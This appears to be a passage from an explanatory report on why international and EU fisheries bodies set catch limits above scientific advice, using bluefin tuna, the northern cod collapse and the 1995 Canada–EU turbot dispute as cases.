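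The three work at German government fisheries institutes, which are the kind of body that supplies scientists to ICES, so they are defending a system their own institutes belong to. Their average is also consistent with large errors on particular stocks, and they concede that models of a changing sea tend to be too optimistic. The problem may extend beyond Europe, since GEOMAR reported that Edgar and colleagues examined 230 stocks worldwide and found that scientists had been recommending limits that were too high. For some stocks, the true excess is therefore probably larger than a comparison with the advice suggests.

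### Whether the gap has narrowed

Carpenter and colleagues found that catch limits in EU waters exceeded scientific advice by 33 percent in 2001 and 7 percent in 2015, measured by tonnage. The share of limits set above the advice stayed at about seven in ten. O'Leary found no improvement up to 2011, but the choice of species may explain part of the difference. Blue whiting, horse mackerel and mackerel make up about half of the excess that Carpenter and colleagues measured, and O'Leary's data include none of them. For the tuna commissions, Galland and colleagues give only totals for all years together, which cannot show a trend.

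More recent counts suggest that EU ministers now follow the advice more often, at least for stocks with a full assessment. In 2024, 80 percent of the limits for such stocks followed the advice, according to ClientEarth's *Taking stock 2024* (2024). The share was 94 percent for stocks that the EU manages alone and 73 percent for those it shares with Britain. Limits above the advice were still more common for stocks that scientists had too little data to assess fully. On average, limits were below the advice for the first time, but an average can hide limits that are still above it, because low limits on other stocks offset them.

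According to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree on fishing opportunities for 2026* (2025), ministers set 81 percent of the 2026 catch limits that the EU decides alone in the Atlantic and the straits between Denmark and Sweden in line with advice based on maximum sustainable yield (MSY). These were the easier limits to set, and there were only 24 of them. Agreements with Britain and Norway covered more than 100 others, and the countries that fish for mackerel had not agreed on a limit.

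Several of these counts come from groups that want lower limits. The Pew Charitable Trusts paid for the tuna study and employs three of its four authors, and ClientEarth is an environmental law charity. Their views could influence choices such as how to score inaction. But British government scientists report a lower rate of compliance than ClientEarth does.

Gilmour and Bell (2026), in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, found that 31 of 79 catch limits for 2026, or 39 percent, followed scientific advice. The number rose from 27 in 2020 to 36 in 2024 and 2025, then fell. For 2026, 47 percent of limits followed the advice where it was based on maximum sustainable yield, but only 15 percent did where it was precautionary, the kind ICES gives when data are limited.

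This test is stricter than comparing each limit with the advice. Many limits cover an area of sea that does not match the stock's range. Such a limit can fail even if it is no higher than the advice, for example when catches exceeded the advice in at least two of the last three years. Seven limits that passed in 2025 failed in 2026, while two went from failing to passing. Only one of the seven, for megrim, failed because the limits now added up to more than the advice. Three limits for ling failed because earlier catches had exceeded the advice. The other three, for sole and a species of ray, failed because special clauses let boats take some of their catch from a neighbouring stock.

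The UK government told Parliament that it had set limits above ICES's headline advice for 18 stocks in 2026, far fewer than the 46 limits that failed Gilmour and Bell's test. The two counts use different units (stocks and catch limits) and different tests, so both may be right.

Some of the 18 limits are for depleted stocks that boats catch by accident while fishing for something else. Scientists may advise no catch of such a stock, but a limit of zero could close healthy fisheries that also catch it. Britain and the EU have agreed to look "beyond single stock catch advice" in these cases and to consider social and economic effects, according to the Scottish Government's *Mixed fisheries and depleted stocks*. For Celtic Sea whiting, the UK government's *Change of circumstances in fishing opportunities for British fishing boats* (2025) defends a limit above the advice by arguing that agreeing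 a limit with neighbouring countries helps keep fishing sustainable. All these decisions are failures under a strict count, whether or not the reasons for them are good.

Fishing pressure has eased over the same period. Fleets were overfishing 67.5 percent of the assessed stocks in the EU's Northeast Atlantic waters in 2003 and 31 percent in 2024, according to a Council of the EU document. Lower limits probably contributed, but so did restrictions on fishing effort and better monitoring.

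The first catch limits set for 2027 were mostly increases. In October 2026, EU ministers raised the Baltic sprat limit by 44 percent, in line with scientific advice, and the central Baltic herring limit by 71 percent, still below the advice, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027* (2026) reports that in November the European Commission proposed limits for 11 stocks in the Atlantic and nearby waters, six of them in line with maximum sustainable yield (MSY). Ministers were to decide on these limits at their December meeting.

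## Why fisheries commissions agree on limits that are too high

Delegates who set a catch limit above the scientific advice usually know what the advice is. In Dubrovnik, ICCAT's members ignored the warning of a collapse when they adopted a plan whose preamble repeated it. The explanation must therefore lie in what members wanted and how the commission turned those wishes into a catch limit.

### The veto and the old limit

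Suppose five countries share a stock and prefer limits of 14,000, 18,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 32,000 tonnes. The further a limit is from a country's preferred figure, the less that country likes it. The current limit is 32,000 tonnes, and it stays in force if the talks fail.

If the countries need consensus, the one that prefers 32,000 tonnes can refuse every lower figure, so the limit stays where it is. If a simple majority is enough, 20,000 wins, because three of the five countries prefer it to anything higher and three prefer it to anything lower. A two-thirds rule requires four of the five to agree, so a cut needs the vote of the country that prefers 25,000. That country would accept 20,000 if the only alternative were 32,000, but it can hold out for a higher limit.

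An objection procedure lets the outvoted country keep fishing as before. If each country has a fifth of any limit, a limit of 20,000 tonnes holds four of them to 4,000 each, while the objector keeps catching 6,400. The total is 22,400 tonnes, far below 32,000. But the other four may not accept this for long, and if they all object too, the catch returns to 32,000.

A veto keeps in place whatever limit is already in force. If the old limit had been 14,000 tonnes, the most cautious country could have blocked every increase. Consensus therefore leads to excessive limits mainly when a stock shrinks or scientists lower their estimate of it, because the old limit stays in force after the advice falls. Eastern bluefin fits this pattern, since its limit barely moved between 1999 and 2008 while the advice fell to about 15,000 tonnes.

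Sixteen bodies manage stocks covered by the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement. Eight require consensus and eight allow votes, according to Schatz (2024), in *Provisions for nullification of conservation and management measures in RFMO objection procedures*. One of the eight that allow votes, the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), still requires consensus for catch limits, so only seven can outvote a member on them.

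| How members adopt a catch limit | Bodies | Way out for a member that disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Southern bluefin tuna (CCSBT), eastern Pacific tuna, southern Indian Ocean, central Bering Sea, central Arctic Ocean, Norway and Russia | None, but each member has a veto |
| Consensus | Antarctic, South East Atlantic | Veto, and a right to object afterwards |
| Consensus (three-quarters vote for most other measures) | Western and central Pacific tuna (WCPFC) | Veto on catch limits; review panel for other measures |
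| Vote | Atlantic tuna (ICCAT), Indian Ocean tuna, Mediterranean, Northwest Atlantic (NAFO), North East Atlantic, North Pacific, South Pacific | Objection |

Most of the commissions that vote require a two-thirds majority, and the South Pacific commission requires three-quarters. Schatz lists ICCAT among those requiring two-thirds, although its 1966 convention ordinarily requires a simple majority.

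Critics of consensus say it produces only measures weak enough for every member to accept. Its defenders reply that governments are more likely to carry out a measure they have accepted, even a weaker one. The argument for objection procedures is similar, since they persuaded fishing countries to join treaties under which others could outvote them. Schatz considers that argument weaker now, because countries bound by the United Nations agreement may not fish a commission's stocks unless they join the commission or apply its rules.

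Some reformers want more voting. A report for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, recommended majority votes on how to share mackerel and similar fish in the Northeast Atlantic, according to Undercurrent News' *New report posits way forward for northeast Atlantic pelagics sharing* (2023). But Schatz warns against general claims about which decision rule is best, because there is a lack of in-depth studies on how these rules affect results.

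The record on bluefin tuna is a reason to doubt that voting would be enough to lower catch limits. ICCAT's rules already allowed votes, and when members did vote, in 2006, the high limit won by ten to four. The median member wanted a limit close to 29,500 tonnes. EU fisheries ministers can also outvote one another, and their limits still exceeded the advice in about two-thirds of the decisions that O'Leary and colleagues examined. A vote lowers the limit only if most members want a lower one. An FAO review makes the more general point that the details of the procedure may make little difference if members lack the will to agree.

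### Paying the holdouts

A country may give up its veto in return for something else. Such side payments can help conservation. If a lower limit is worth a total of $10 million to four countries and costs the fifth $4 million, the four can pay it $5 million and all five gain. But the fifth knows the others need its consent and may ask for $9 million, and the others learn that they can gain by appearing reluctant.

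Members can also offer each other larger catches in return for agreement, which works against the purpose of the deal. Seto and Hanich (2018), in *The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission*, describe an example from Manila in December 2017, when about 700 delegates met to replace the WCPFC's rules for tropical tuna. Japan and the small Pacific island states pressed for strong measures. The United States and China demanded increases in their own limits above the recommended levels.

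Negotiators reached the deal in the final hours. Japan in effect gave China some of its unused catch allowance. The United States pooled the unused allowances of its Pacific territories, which let its Hawaiian longline fleet, which fishes with long lines of baited hooks, almost double its permitted catch. The giver loses little by handing over an unused allowance, but a fleet that wants the fish will use it. A deal of this kind can therefore satisfy all the negotiators and still put more pressure on the stock.

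Seto and Hanich conclude that the package did not limit fishing to the levels scientists recommended. It left bigeye tuna with a more than 20 percent risk of falling below an acceptable biomass. They think the main obstacle is disagreement over who should bear the cuts, since delegations make the conservation arguments that protect their own interests and dispute the rest.

### Patience and shares

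Even a country that trusts its neighbours may have little to gain from a cut. Suppose ten members with equal shares each give up 1,000 tonnes now, and in ten years the larger stock yields a single extra catch of 15,000 tonnes. Each member then gets back 1,500 tonnes. Whether this is a good bargain depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government marks down future gains compared with present ones. The break-even rate δ satisfies:

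1,000 × (1 + δ)¹⁰ = 1,500

This gives a δ of about 4 percent. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the future 1,500 tonnes are worth about 1,230 tonnes today, and the cut is worthwhile. At 8 percent, they are worth only about 695. A minister who faces an election in two years, or a boat owner with a bank loan, may well discount more steeply than that.

A member's gain from cutting its catch also depends on who else cuts. A member that cuts alone adds 1,500 tonnes to the later catch but gets back only its tenth, 150 tonnes, so it loses at any discount rate above zero. If the other nine cut and it does not, it gets 1,350 tonnes without giving up any catch. If members think that newcomers will claim a third of the extra fish, each can expect only 1,000 tonnes back, and even a perfectly patient government gains nothing.

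An impatient owner can ruin a fish stock even without competitors. The mathematician Colin Clark showed this in *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973) by treating fish as an investment. Fish left in the water multiply at a yearly rate of at most r, the growth rate of a very small stock, while money from fish caught today grows at the discount rate δ. If fishing costs almost nothing, an owner who cares only about profit does best to catch and sell the whole stock when δ exceeds r.

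Fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful, which makes waiting more attractive. A growing stock offers both more fish and more profit on each one, and this at most doubles the return on waiting. Clark therefore concluded that liquidating the stock is sure to pay when the discount rate, δ, is more than twice the stock's maximum growth rate, r, provided that even the last fish sells for at least what it costs to catch.

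For the invented stock in the first section, with r = 0.4, that would take a discount rate above 80 percent, or above 40 percent if costs were negligible. No government discounts the future that heavily. But for an animal whose population grows by only 3 percent a year, a rate between 3 and 6 percent is enough.

Several owners make matters much worse. In a model of n identical countries that compete for one stock, McWhinnie (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries*, derives the stock that remains when each country maximizes its own profit and takes the others' fishing effort as given. If fishing costs are zero, the result reduces to:

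B = K(1 − nδ/r) / (n + 1)

K is again the size of the unfished stock, which is 400,000 tonnes in the invented case. The table applies the formula to that stock, which gives its maximum sustainable yield when its size is 200,000 tonnes.

| Countries fishing | Stock left at a discount rate of 4% | Stock left at a discount rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180,000 t | 150,000 t |
| 2 | 107,000 t | 67,000 t |
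| 4 | 48,000 t | 0 t |
| 10 | 0 t | 0 t |

In the model, ten countries that each have a discount rate of 4 percent fish a stock to exhaustion, which a single owner would do only at a rate of 40 percent. Real fleets stop earlier, because the last fish cost too much to find. The model also assumes that the countries make no agreement, while commissions exist to reach one. But it describes roughly what members can expect if the talks break down, and a delegate who expects little future benefit from the stock has less reason to make concessions.

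McWhinnie tested the prediction on 208 combinations of species and ocean area, which together supply almost 40 percent of the world's marine catch. After adjustments for prices, interest rates, biology and the quality of government, the chance that a stock was fully exploited, overexploited or depleted rose with the number of countries whose waters it was fished in. The raw averages show no such pattern, so the finding depends a good deal on the adjustments. In 1994 about 12 countries shared the typical overexploited stock, but almost as many shared the typical moderately exploited one, and fewer than eight shared the typical depleted one.

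Later work on a larger scale supports this. In *Essays on International Fisheries Management*, Salenius (2021) examined almost 1,300 international stocks and found that those harvested by more countries were more likely to be overexploited or collapsed. Most of the analysis infers a stock's condition from its catches, which can fall for reasons other than a decline in the stock, but the result was similar for a smaller set of stocks with direct biomass estimates.

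The potential gains from cooperation are large. Salenius modelled Norway, Iceland and the EU fishing for herring, mackerel and blue whiting in the Northeast Atlantic. In the model, the fishery is worth over 91 percent more if the three parties cooperate and take account of how the species eat one another and compete than if they do neither. Without cooperation, the mackerel stock ends up depleted. Mackerel is also the stock for which the countries concerned had no agreed limit for 2026.

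### Boats, jobs and delegations

When a catch limit is cut, boat owners in particular ports know they will lose out the next season. The gain goes to whoever is still fishing in ten years, and to consumers who will never notice it. A minister who accepts a low limit therefore hears from the boat owners at once and gets little thanks from anyone else.

The pressure to set high limits is stronger when a fleet is too large. If a country has eight boats that can each catch 5,000 tonnes and its quota falls from 40,000 tonnes to 15,000, five of the boats have no work, but their owners still have to repay the loans. By the 2000s, bluefin boats could catch far more than the stock could replace, according to a chapter by Fromentin and Rouyer in Garcia and Ye's *Rebuilding of marine fisheries* (2018). Demand for sashimi in Japan had driven up the price from the 1980s, and fleets had become larger and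 more efficient. Tuna farming, in which companies fatten live-caught tuna in cages, then gave the fleets another market.

Subsidies add to the pressure for high limits. They lower the cost of fishing by helping to pay for boats or fuel, and in McWhinnie's model lower costs lead to a smaller stock. They also keep boats in a declining fishery that would otherwise have left, and the owners then lobby for a high limit the next time one is set. A fleet built with public money to create jobs is politically hard to shrink, because the government that has to cut the quota also encouraged the investment.

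Industry representatives also attend the meetings where limits are set. Greenpeace's *Corporate influence on high seas fisheries management* (2026), written by a consultancy, found that about 28 to 29 percent of delegates at eight commissions from 2021 to 2025 had stated ties to fishing companies, processors or their associations. The EU sent 162 people to ICCAT's 2024 meeting, and the 63 from industry outnumbered the whole delegation of any other member. Petersson, who studies lobbying at the commissions, notes that industry representatives usually belong to national delegations and come back year after year. Environmental groups send fewer people, mostly as observers.

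Greenpeace, which campaigns against industrial fishing, concedes in its report that a head count does not prove influence and that companies probably do their most effective lobbying in national capitals. An industry also does not always want a higher limit. American boat owners wanted a lower one for eastern bluefin to protect their own western stock. Companies defend their own catch, which usually means seeking a higher limit for the stocks they depend on.

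Ministers who give way are hard to blame, because EU governments publish the outcome of their fisheries talks but not the negotiations, and voters cannot tell who asked for what. Carpenter and colleagues tried to work this out from the results, assuming that countries whose limits end up above the advice either pushed for them or failed to prevent them. By this measure, Denmark and Britain received the most tonnes above the advice from 2001 to 2015, and Spain and Portugal exceeded it by the largest percentage. Using this method can lead to blaming the wrong government, since a country with a large share of a stock gains from an excess even if another country demanded it.

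Voss and colleagues tested whether the gap between limit and advice for their 73 stocks varied with the size and condition of the stock, the number of countries fishing it, and economic conditions in the country with the largest share. They fitted a curve to each factor instead of assuming a straight line. Three factors predicted a larger gap: a bigger stock, more countries (above about five) and higher fish consumption per person. Together they accounted for 64 percent of the variation.

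Much of that figure comes from measuring the gap in tonnes, since an excess of 10 percent is a much larger tonnage for a big stock than for a small one. When the researchers divided the gap by the size of the stock, the remaining factors explained only 12.5 percent of the variation. The number of countries and fish consumption still mattered, as did unemployment, which was associated with a larger gap once it passed 9.4 percent.

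This gives some support to the idea that ministers raise limits to protect jobs. But employment in fishing itself, which should matter most if that idea is right, dropped out of the model. Whether the stock was above or below its usual size made no significant difference either. Most of what determines how far a limit exceeds the advice remains unexplained. The test also covers only stocks in the Northeast Atlantic and the Baltic, not those managed by the tuna commissions.

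### Doubt as a reason to wait

Estimates of a fish stock are always uncertain, and people who dislike the scientific advice can use this against it. *The spectre of uncertainty in management of exploited fish stocks* (Fromentin, Bonhommeau and colleagues, 2014) found that lobbies used uncertainty about bluefin to discredit science-based management. The fishing industry argued that the assessments were too uncertain to justify painful cuts, and pressed governments for higher limits than the advice supported. Fromentin and Rouyer add that managers often see uncertainty as a sign of poor advice, whereas scientists regard it as a normal part of any estimate.

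The argument is incomplete because an uncertain estimate can as easily be too high as too low, and an estimate that is too high does more harm. In the invented example, the estimate is 100,000 tonnes and the catch is 30,000 tonnes a year. If the stock is really 120,000 tonnes, the surplus is 33,600, and the fleets leave 3,600 tonnes of it in the water to breed. If the stock is only 80,000 tonnes, the same catch empties it in the eighth year. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to set a lower limit, as the precautionary approach requires.

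Raising doubt about the science works as a tactic because fleets keep fishing under the old limit while scientists study the question further. A delegate only has to show that they need another year, not that they are wrong. Members can also create the doubt themselves, since they supply the data. For the 2008 bluefin assessment, most of the data missed the deadline. Whatever the reasons for the delay, a country that reports late weakens advice that might have cut its own quota.

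Some environmental groups have used the same tactic, according to Fromentin and Rouyer. When scientists reported the first signs of a bluefin recovery, these groups cited weaknesses in the assessment to argue for keeping limits low. Campaigners had earlier spoken of extinction, which the science did not support. Both scientists still consider the campaigners' error less dangerous, because setting the catch too low costs the fleets income, while setting it too high can destroy the stock.

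### Gradual cuts and weak enforcement

A catch limit above the scientific advice is not always a failure, because biologists advise on fish, while governments also have to consider towns that depend on fishing. EU law made room for this by calling for sustainable fishing rates by 2015 where possible and "on a progressive, incremental basis" by 2020 at the latest.

In the invented fishery, a gradual cut has surprisingly small drawbacks, and a government could reasonably choose it. An immediate cut from 30,000 tonnes a year to 15,000 brings the stock to 200,000 tonnes by the end of year five. If the fleets instead reduce their catch by 3,000 tonnes a year until it reaches 15,000, the stock reaches 200,000 tonnes in year seven. Over those seven years they catch 135,000 tonnes, compared with 155,000 under the immediate cut, but they lose only 3,000 tonnes in the first year instead of 15,000.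 Even if the stock starts at only 80,000 tonnes, it recovers within ten years under the gradual cut.

Reducing limits gradually only works if the later cuts happen, and each meets the same opposition as the first. The European Commission counted 36 stocks with limits in line with maximum sustainable yield in 2015 and 36 again in 2016, according to *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016), a post on a London School of Economics blog. ICCAT's 2006 plan was also gradual, but its limits started so far above the scientific advice that even the final one, for 2010, exceeded it by 10,500 tonnes.

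Others argue that compliance matters more than the limit itself, and for bluefin they have a strong case. In 2007 scientists advised a limit of about 15,000 tonnes and ICCAT set one of 29,500, but ICCAT's scientists estimated that actual catches in this period were around 50,000. On these figures, catches exceeded the advice by about 35,000 tonnes, of which about 20,500 came from fishing beyond the limit and 14,500 from the limit being set above the advice.

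Even if the fleets had fully obeyed the limits, they could have taken almost twice what the scientists advised. *Follow the Leader*, a review of the commissions' practice, concludes that under most of them fishing would still be unsustainable without better decisions, even if it were all legal and fully reported. High limits and cheating also reinforce each other, since a country that expects its neighbours to cheat has little reason to accept a low limit.

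## Opting out of a limit: cod, turbot and the Northwest Atlantic

ICCAT's members jointly adopted the high limits for eastern bluefin. The Northwest Atlantic commission agreed on tighter limits, but one member, the European Community, opted out of several and gave its own boats larger quotas.

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) regulates fishing beyond Canada's 200-mile zone. About a tenth of the Grand Bank, a shallow fishing ground off Newfoundland, lies outside the zone, in two areas known as the Nose and the Tail. Cod, plaice and turbot swim back and forth across the boundary.

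### The objection procedure

Under NAFO's original convention of 1978, a member opted out as follows:

1. Delegates adopted a proposal, such as a catch limit with its quotas, and NAFO's secretariat notified every member.
2. Each member had 60 days to object. If none did, the proposal became binding on all of them.
3. An objection delayed the proposal by 40 days, and other members could use that time to object as well.
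4. The proposal then bound everyone except the objectors. If a majority objected, it bound only those members that still agreed to follow it.
5. A member that had accepted a measure could also leave it later, by giving a year's notice once the measure had been in force for a year.

In June 1979, for example, delegates adopted limits for eight stocks. On 9 August the Community objected to one of them, the limit for redfish on the Flemish Cap, a bank farther east. According to NAFO, the other seven limits took effect on 14 August, and the redfish limit took effect on 19 September for every member except the Community.

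Before 2017, an objector did not have to give reasons or accept any other catch limit. The revised convention, in force since that year, requires an explanation and lets an ad hoc panel review the objection. But a Canadian member of Parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, understood the new rules to mean that an objector can reject the outcome of the review and keep fishing, leaving other members to seek a ruling under the law of the sea.

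### Larger quotas for European boats

Spain and Portugal, which both had large long-distance fleets, joined the Community in 1986. From 1985 to 1991 the Community lodged about 48 objections. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, reports the Canadian view that NAFO had worked smoothly until the two countries were about to join.

The gap was widest for northern cod, the stock off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. NAFO had banned fishing for it outside Canada's zone since 1986, but the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 500/87* (1987) allowed Community boats to catch 68,560 tonnes in 1987. It also allowed them 26,400 tonnes of cod from the southern Grand Bank, which was 80 percent of NAFO's limit for all countries. NAFO still listed Spain and Portugal separately that year and gave them a combined 12,095 tonnes.

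| Stock | Year | European quota under NAFO | Community's own quota or catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| American plaice | 1986 | 700 t | 21,161 t caught |
| American plaice | 1987 | 610 t | 17,014 t caught |
| Southern Grand Bank cod | 1987 | 12,095 t (Spain and Portugal) | 26,400 t allowed |
| Northern cod outside Canada's zone | 1987 | 0 t | 68,560 t allowed |
| Northern cod outside Canada's zone | 1991 | 0 t | 24,464 t reported; 41,900 t by Canada's estimate |

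The plaice figures come from Canada's delegate, as recorded in NAFO's *Report of the Special Meeting of the Fisheries Commission* (1995). Canada was a party to the dispute, but its delegate cited the European fleet's own reported catches.

NAFO kept cutting its limits. For southern Grand Bank cod, the total fell from 40,000 tonnes in NAFO's *Quota Table for 1988* to 18,600 tonnes in 1990. The Community's share stayed at about 37 percent, so its quota fell from 14,750 tonnes to 6,860. If it had stayed in the agreement, it would have lost more than half its cod from this stock in two years.

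The Community argued that it had a right to fish in international waters, that its boats had worked these grounds for centuries, and that NAFO could not justify a ban on northern cod while Canada fished the same stock inside its zone. The last point had some force, since Canada's limit for 1987 was 256,000 tonnes and NAFO was asking everyone else to catch nothing. But on average only 3 to 5 percent of the stock was outside the zone, and the Community's quota equaled 27 percent of Canada's limit.

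### The collapse of northern cod

For a century before 1950, fleets took about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year. Catches then climbed to 800,000 tonnes in 1968, as European trawlers worked the spawning grounds, and fell to 139,000 tonnes by 1978. Canada had claimed its 200-mile zone in 1977. So little of the stock was outside the zone that Canada managed all of it, and it raised the catch limit from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984, as Emery recounts. In 1982 a federal task force predicted a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987.

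Canada's policy from 1984 was to catch about 16 percent of the fishable stock each year, but scientists had underestimated how hard the fleets were fishing and so overestimated the stock. The 235,000 tonnes caught in 1987 would have been 16 percent of a stock of about 1.47 million tonnes, but 24 percent of a stock of only 980,000 tonnes. In early 1989 the scientists made a correction of roughly this size, concluding that the stock was about two-thirds as large as they had thought in 1987. Until then, the limits seem to have been too high mainly because the scientific advice was too high.

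A review panel led by Leslie Harris later said that better boats, nets and fish-finding electronics were a likely source of such errors. These improvements had also complicated the bluefin assessments. Inshore fishers with small boats had also questioned the state of the stock in the mid-1980s, after their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986. But their catch had recovered to 113,000 tonnes in 1990, two years before the fishery closed, so it was not a reliable warning either.

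After the correction, the government did override its scientists. They advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to "minimize job losses" and keep the stock near its current size. In 1991 the fishery supported about 31,000 jobs, nine-tenths of them in Newfoundland and Labrador. The fleets caught 253,000 tonnes in 1989, which was 128,000 more than the scientists had advised. Of that excess, 110,000 tonnes came from setting the limit above the advice and 18,000 from fishing beyond the limit. For bluefin in 2007, fishing beyond the limit made up the larger part of the excess.

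In 1990 the Harris panel urged the government to reduce fishing mortality to 0.30 at once and to 0.20 as soon as possible. The share of the fish that a fleet catches in a year at a given fishing mortality is:

share caught = F / (F + M) × (1 − e^−(F + M))

F is the rate of deaths from fishing and M is the rate of natural deaths, which scientists usually put at 0.2 for cod. The panel therefore asked for a catch of about 24 percent of the fish at first and then 16 percent, which was already official policy. The minister rejected a further cut that year because of the hardship it would cause, and left the limit at about 199,000 tonnes.

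From 1989 to 1991 the fleets caught about 622,000 tonnes by official figures. If they had caught the advised 125,000 tonnes a year, they would have left roughly 250,000 tonnes more in the water. Some of those fish would have died anyway and others would have grown, but that is a large amount compared with the 520,000 to 640,000 tonnes that scientists estimated were left in 1992. Following the advice would probably have made the collapse less severe, though it might not have prevented it.

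In February 1992 the minister cut the limit to 120,000 tonnes. In June NAFO's Scientific Council, meeting at Canada's request, found the stock at or near its lowest recorded level and suggested a catch of 50,000 tonnes for the year under Canada's own policy. On 2 July the minister went further and closed the fishery for two years. About 19,000 fishers and plant workers qualified for emergency payments. The weight of spawning fish had fallen from about 400,000 tonnes to between 72,000 and 110,000 in four years.

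Canadian boats took most of the fish in 1986, 1988, 1989 and 1991, under limits that Canada had set, though many Canadians blamed foreign trawlers. Subtracting Canada's catch from the total gives a foreign share of about 24 percent in 1986 and 10 percent in 1988. For 1991, Canada's estimates imply 29 percent. These are still large shares for fleets working at the edge of the stock, and in 1989 foreign boats pushed the total catch over the limit.

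Bottom waters off Labrador and Newfoundland had also been cooling since the mid-1980s. The Scientific Council thought that seals had probably contributed to the decline but that they could not account for it, and it considered the cause unclear. Cold water may help explain why the stock fell so fast at the end, but not why the 1989 limit was nearly twice what scientists had advised.

Canada's representative conceded in the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada) Verbatim Record* (1998) that many countries shared the blame and that Canada had made its own mistakes. That seems right, so northern cod is only partly a case of ignored advice. It is also a poor example of a commission's failure, because Canada controlled most of the fishery and still set the limit too high. In September 1992, with the Canadian fishery closed, the European Community agreed for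 the first time to stop fishing northern cod outside Canada's zone in 1993.

### The turbot dispute

As catches of other fish fell, European trawlers turned to turbot (also called Greenland halibut), a flatfish they caught in deep water outside Canada's zone. NAFO's scientists had warned about the size of these catches. In 1994, over the EU's objections, NAFO set its first limit for the stock, 27,000 tonnes for 1995. Delegates met in Brussels at the end of January to divide it.

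Canada wanted 75 percent, pointing out that it had a long fishing record and that most past catches came from inside its zone. Russia asked for 20 percent, citing its earlier catches and more than 70 research surveys. The EU proposed counting only catches from the last three years, when its own boats had caught the most. Canada replied that this would reward the EU for ignoring scientific warnings. The EU's delegate said that the EU fleet had opened a new deep-water fishery, and that Canada's record at ICCAT left it in no position to lecture others on conservation.

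The EU and Canada disagreed about how much the European boats had caught that month. The EU's figures implied 1,673 tonnes by 30 January, while Canada estimated 3,000 to 3,200. NAFO then gave the EU about 3,400 tonnes for the whole year and Canada about 60 percent of the limit. If Canada's estimate was right, the European fleet had caught nearly all of its annual quota before NAFO set it.

The EU objected and set itself a quota of more than 18,000 tonnes, according to Ritimo, a French information network. If every other member had caught its full quota, the total catch would have reached at least 41,600 tonnes, 54 percent above the limit.

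Under NAFO's inspection scheme, Canadian officers could board European boats and record violations, but it was up to the boat's own government to prosecute. In 1990 the Canadian government had refused to act alone outside its zone because, in a statement Emery quotes, international law "does not at this stage permit" it. But in May 1994 Parliament authorized officers to seize foreign boats on the high seas part of the Grand Bank, by force if necessary. The government withdrew disputes over such measures from the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice on the same day it introduced the bill.

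At first Canada's rules covered only stateless boats and those flying the flags of six countries, including Panama and Belize. On 3 March 1995 Canada added boats from Spain and Portugal. Six days later, Canadian government vessels stopped the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 miles from the coast, arrested its captain and took the ship to St. John's, according to the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)* (1998). Canada released the captain on bail after three days and the ship on bond after six. Spain and the European Community protested that only a ship's flag state has authority over it on the high seas. Canada answered that it had to stop the overfishing.

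The two sides settled in April, though neither gave up its view of the law. Canada removed Spain and Portugal from its rules, dropped the charges, repaid the bail and bond with interest and returned the fish it had confiscated, according to the Canadian government's written pleading to the Court, the *Contre-mémoire du Canada* (1996).

Canada accepted 10,000 tonnes of turbot for 1995, less than its NAFO quota, according to *Canada/EU reach agreement to conserve and protect straddling stocks*. The EU could catch 5,013 tonnes from 15 April on top of what it had already taken, so it could end the year with more than NAFO had offered it in February.

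Canada in effect traded some of its fish for much tighter enforcement. Its agreement with the European Community required observers on the boats within 15 days and satellite trackers on 35 percent of them as soon as practical. It also included more inspections, a minimum fish size and prompt penalties. NAFO extended the observer and tracker rules to all members' boats in the area as a pilot project for 1996 and 1997. The seizure seems to have made the EU settle quickly, but few countries could or would use their government ships this way, and a weaker country bordering the same fishing ground could not have done so.

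Spain had sued in March 1995 and kept its case going after the settlement. It argued that Canada's exclusion could cover only measures that were lawful under international law. In December 1998 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 5 that it had no jurisdiction. It held that whether the exclusion covered the dispute did not depend on whether the seizure was lawful, and it never ruled on the seizure's lawfulness.

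### Cod fishing again

The closure of the northern cod fishery was meant to last two years but lasted 32. Canada reopened the fishery commercially in 2024 with a limit of 18,000 tonnes and raised the limit to 38,000 tonnes for the season beginning in mid-2025, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2025 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*.

With the reopening, NAFO again had to decide how much boats outside the zone could catch. A Canadian official quoted on openparliament.ca said that the EU had asked NAFO's members to reopen their part of the fishery by email vote, then withdrew the motion so that members could discuss it at the annual meeting. In June 2025, five days after Canada chose its limit, NAFO set a total of 40,000 tonnes and reserved 5 percent, or 2,000 tonnes, for members other than Canada. The EU's quota was 1,552 tonnes, according to the Council of the European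 Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2025/202* (2025).

Canada's limit counts as 95 percent of NAFO's total, so the total depends on Canada's decision. The foreign share now rises and falls with Canada's own, which addresses the Community's old complaint about a ban that applied only outside the zone. But if Canada sets its limit too high, NAFO's total will also be too high.

Canada more than doubled its northern cod limit in 2025, before its scientists placed the stock in the "healthy zone", the highest of three categories in Canada's system for rating stocks. The 2026 assessment put it there for the first time since the 1992 closure, according to ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium*. Canada then raised the limit by 55 percent, to 59,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister, Joanne Thompson, credited "science-based management and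 real conversations with harvesters" in the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026).

Critics quoted by ILR Today said the increase ignored scientific warnings. They argued that the government had changed the benchmarks for recovery and played down the stock's low productivity, shortage of older fish and limited food supply. They put the total catch at more than 65,000 tonnes, including fish caught by foreign boats and by people fishing for their own food.

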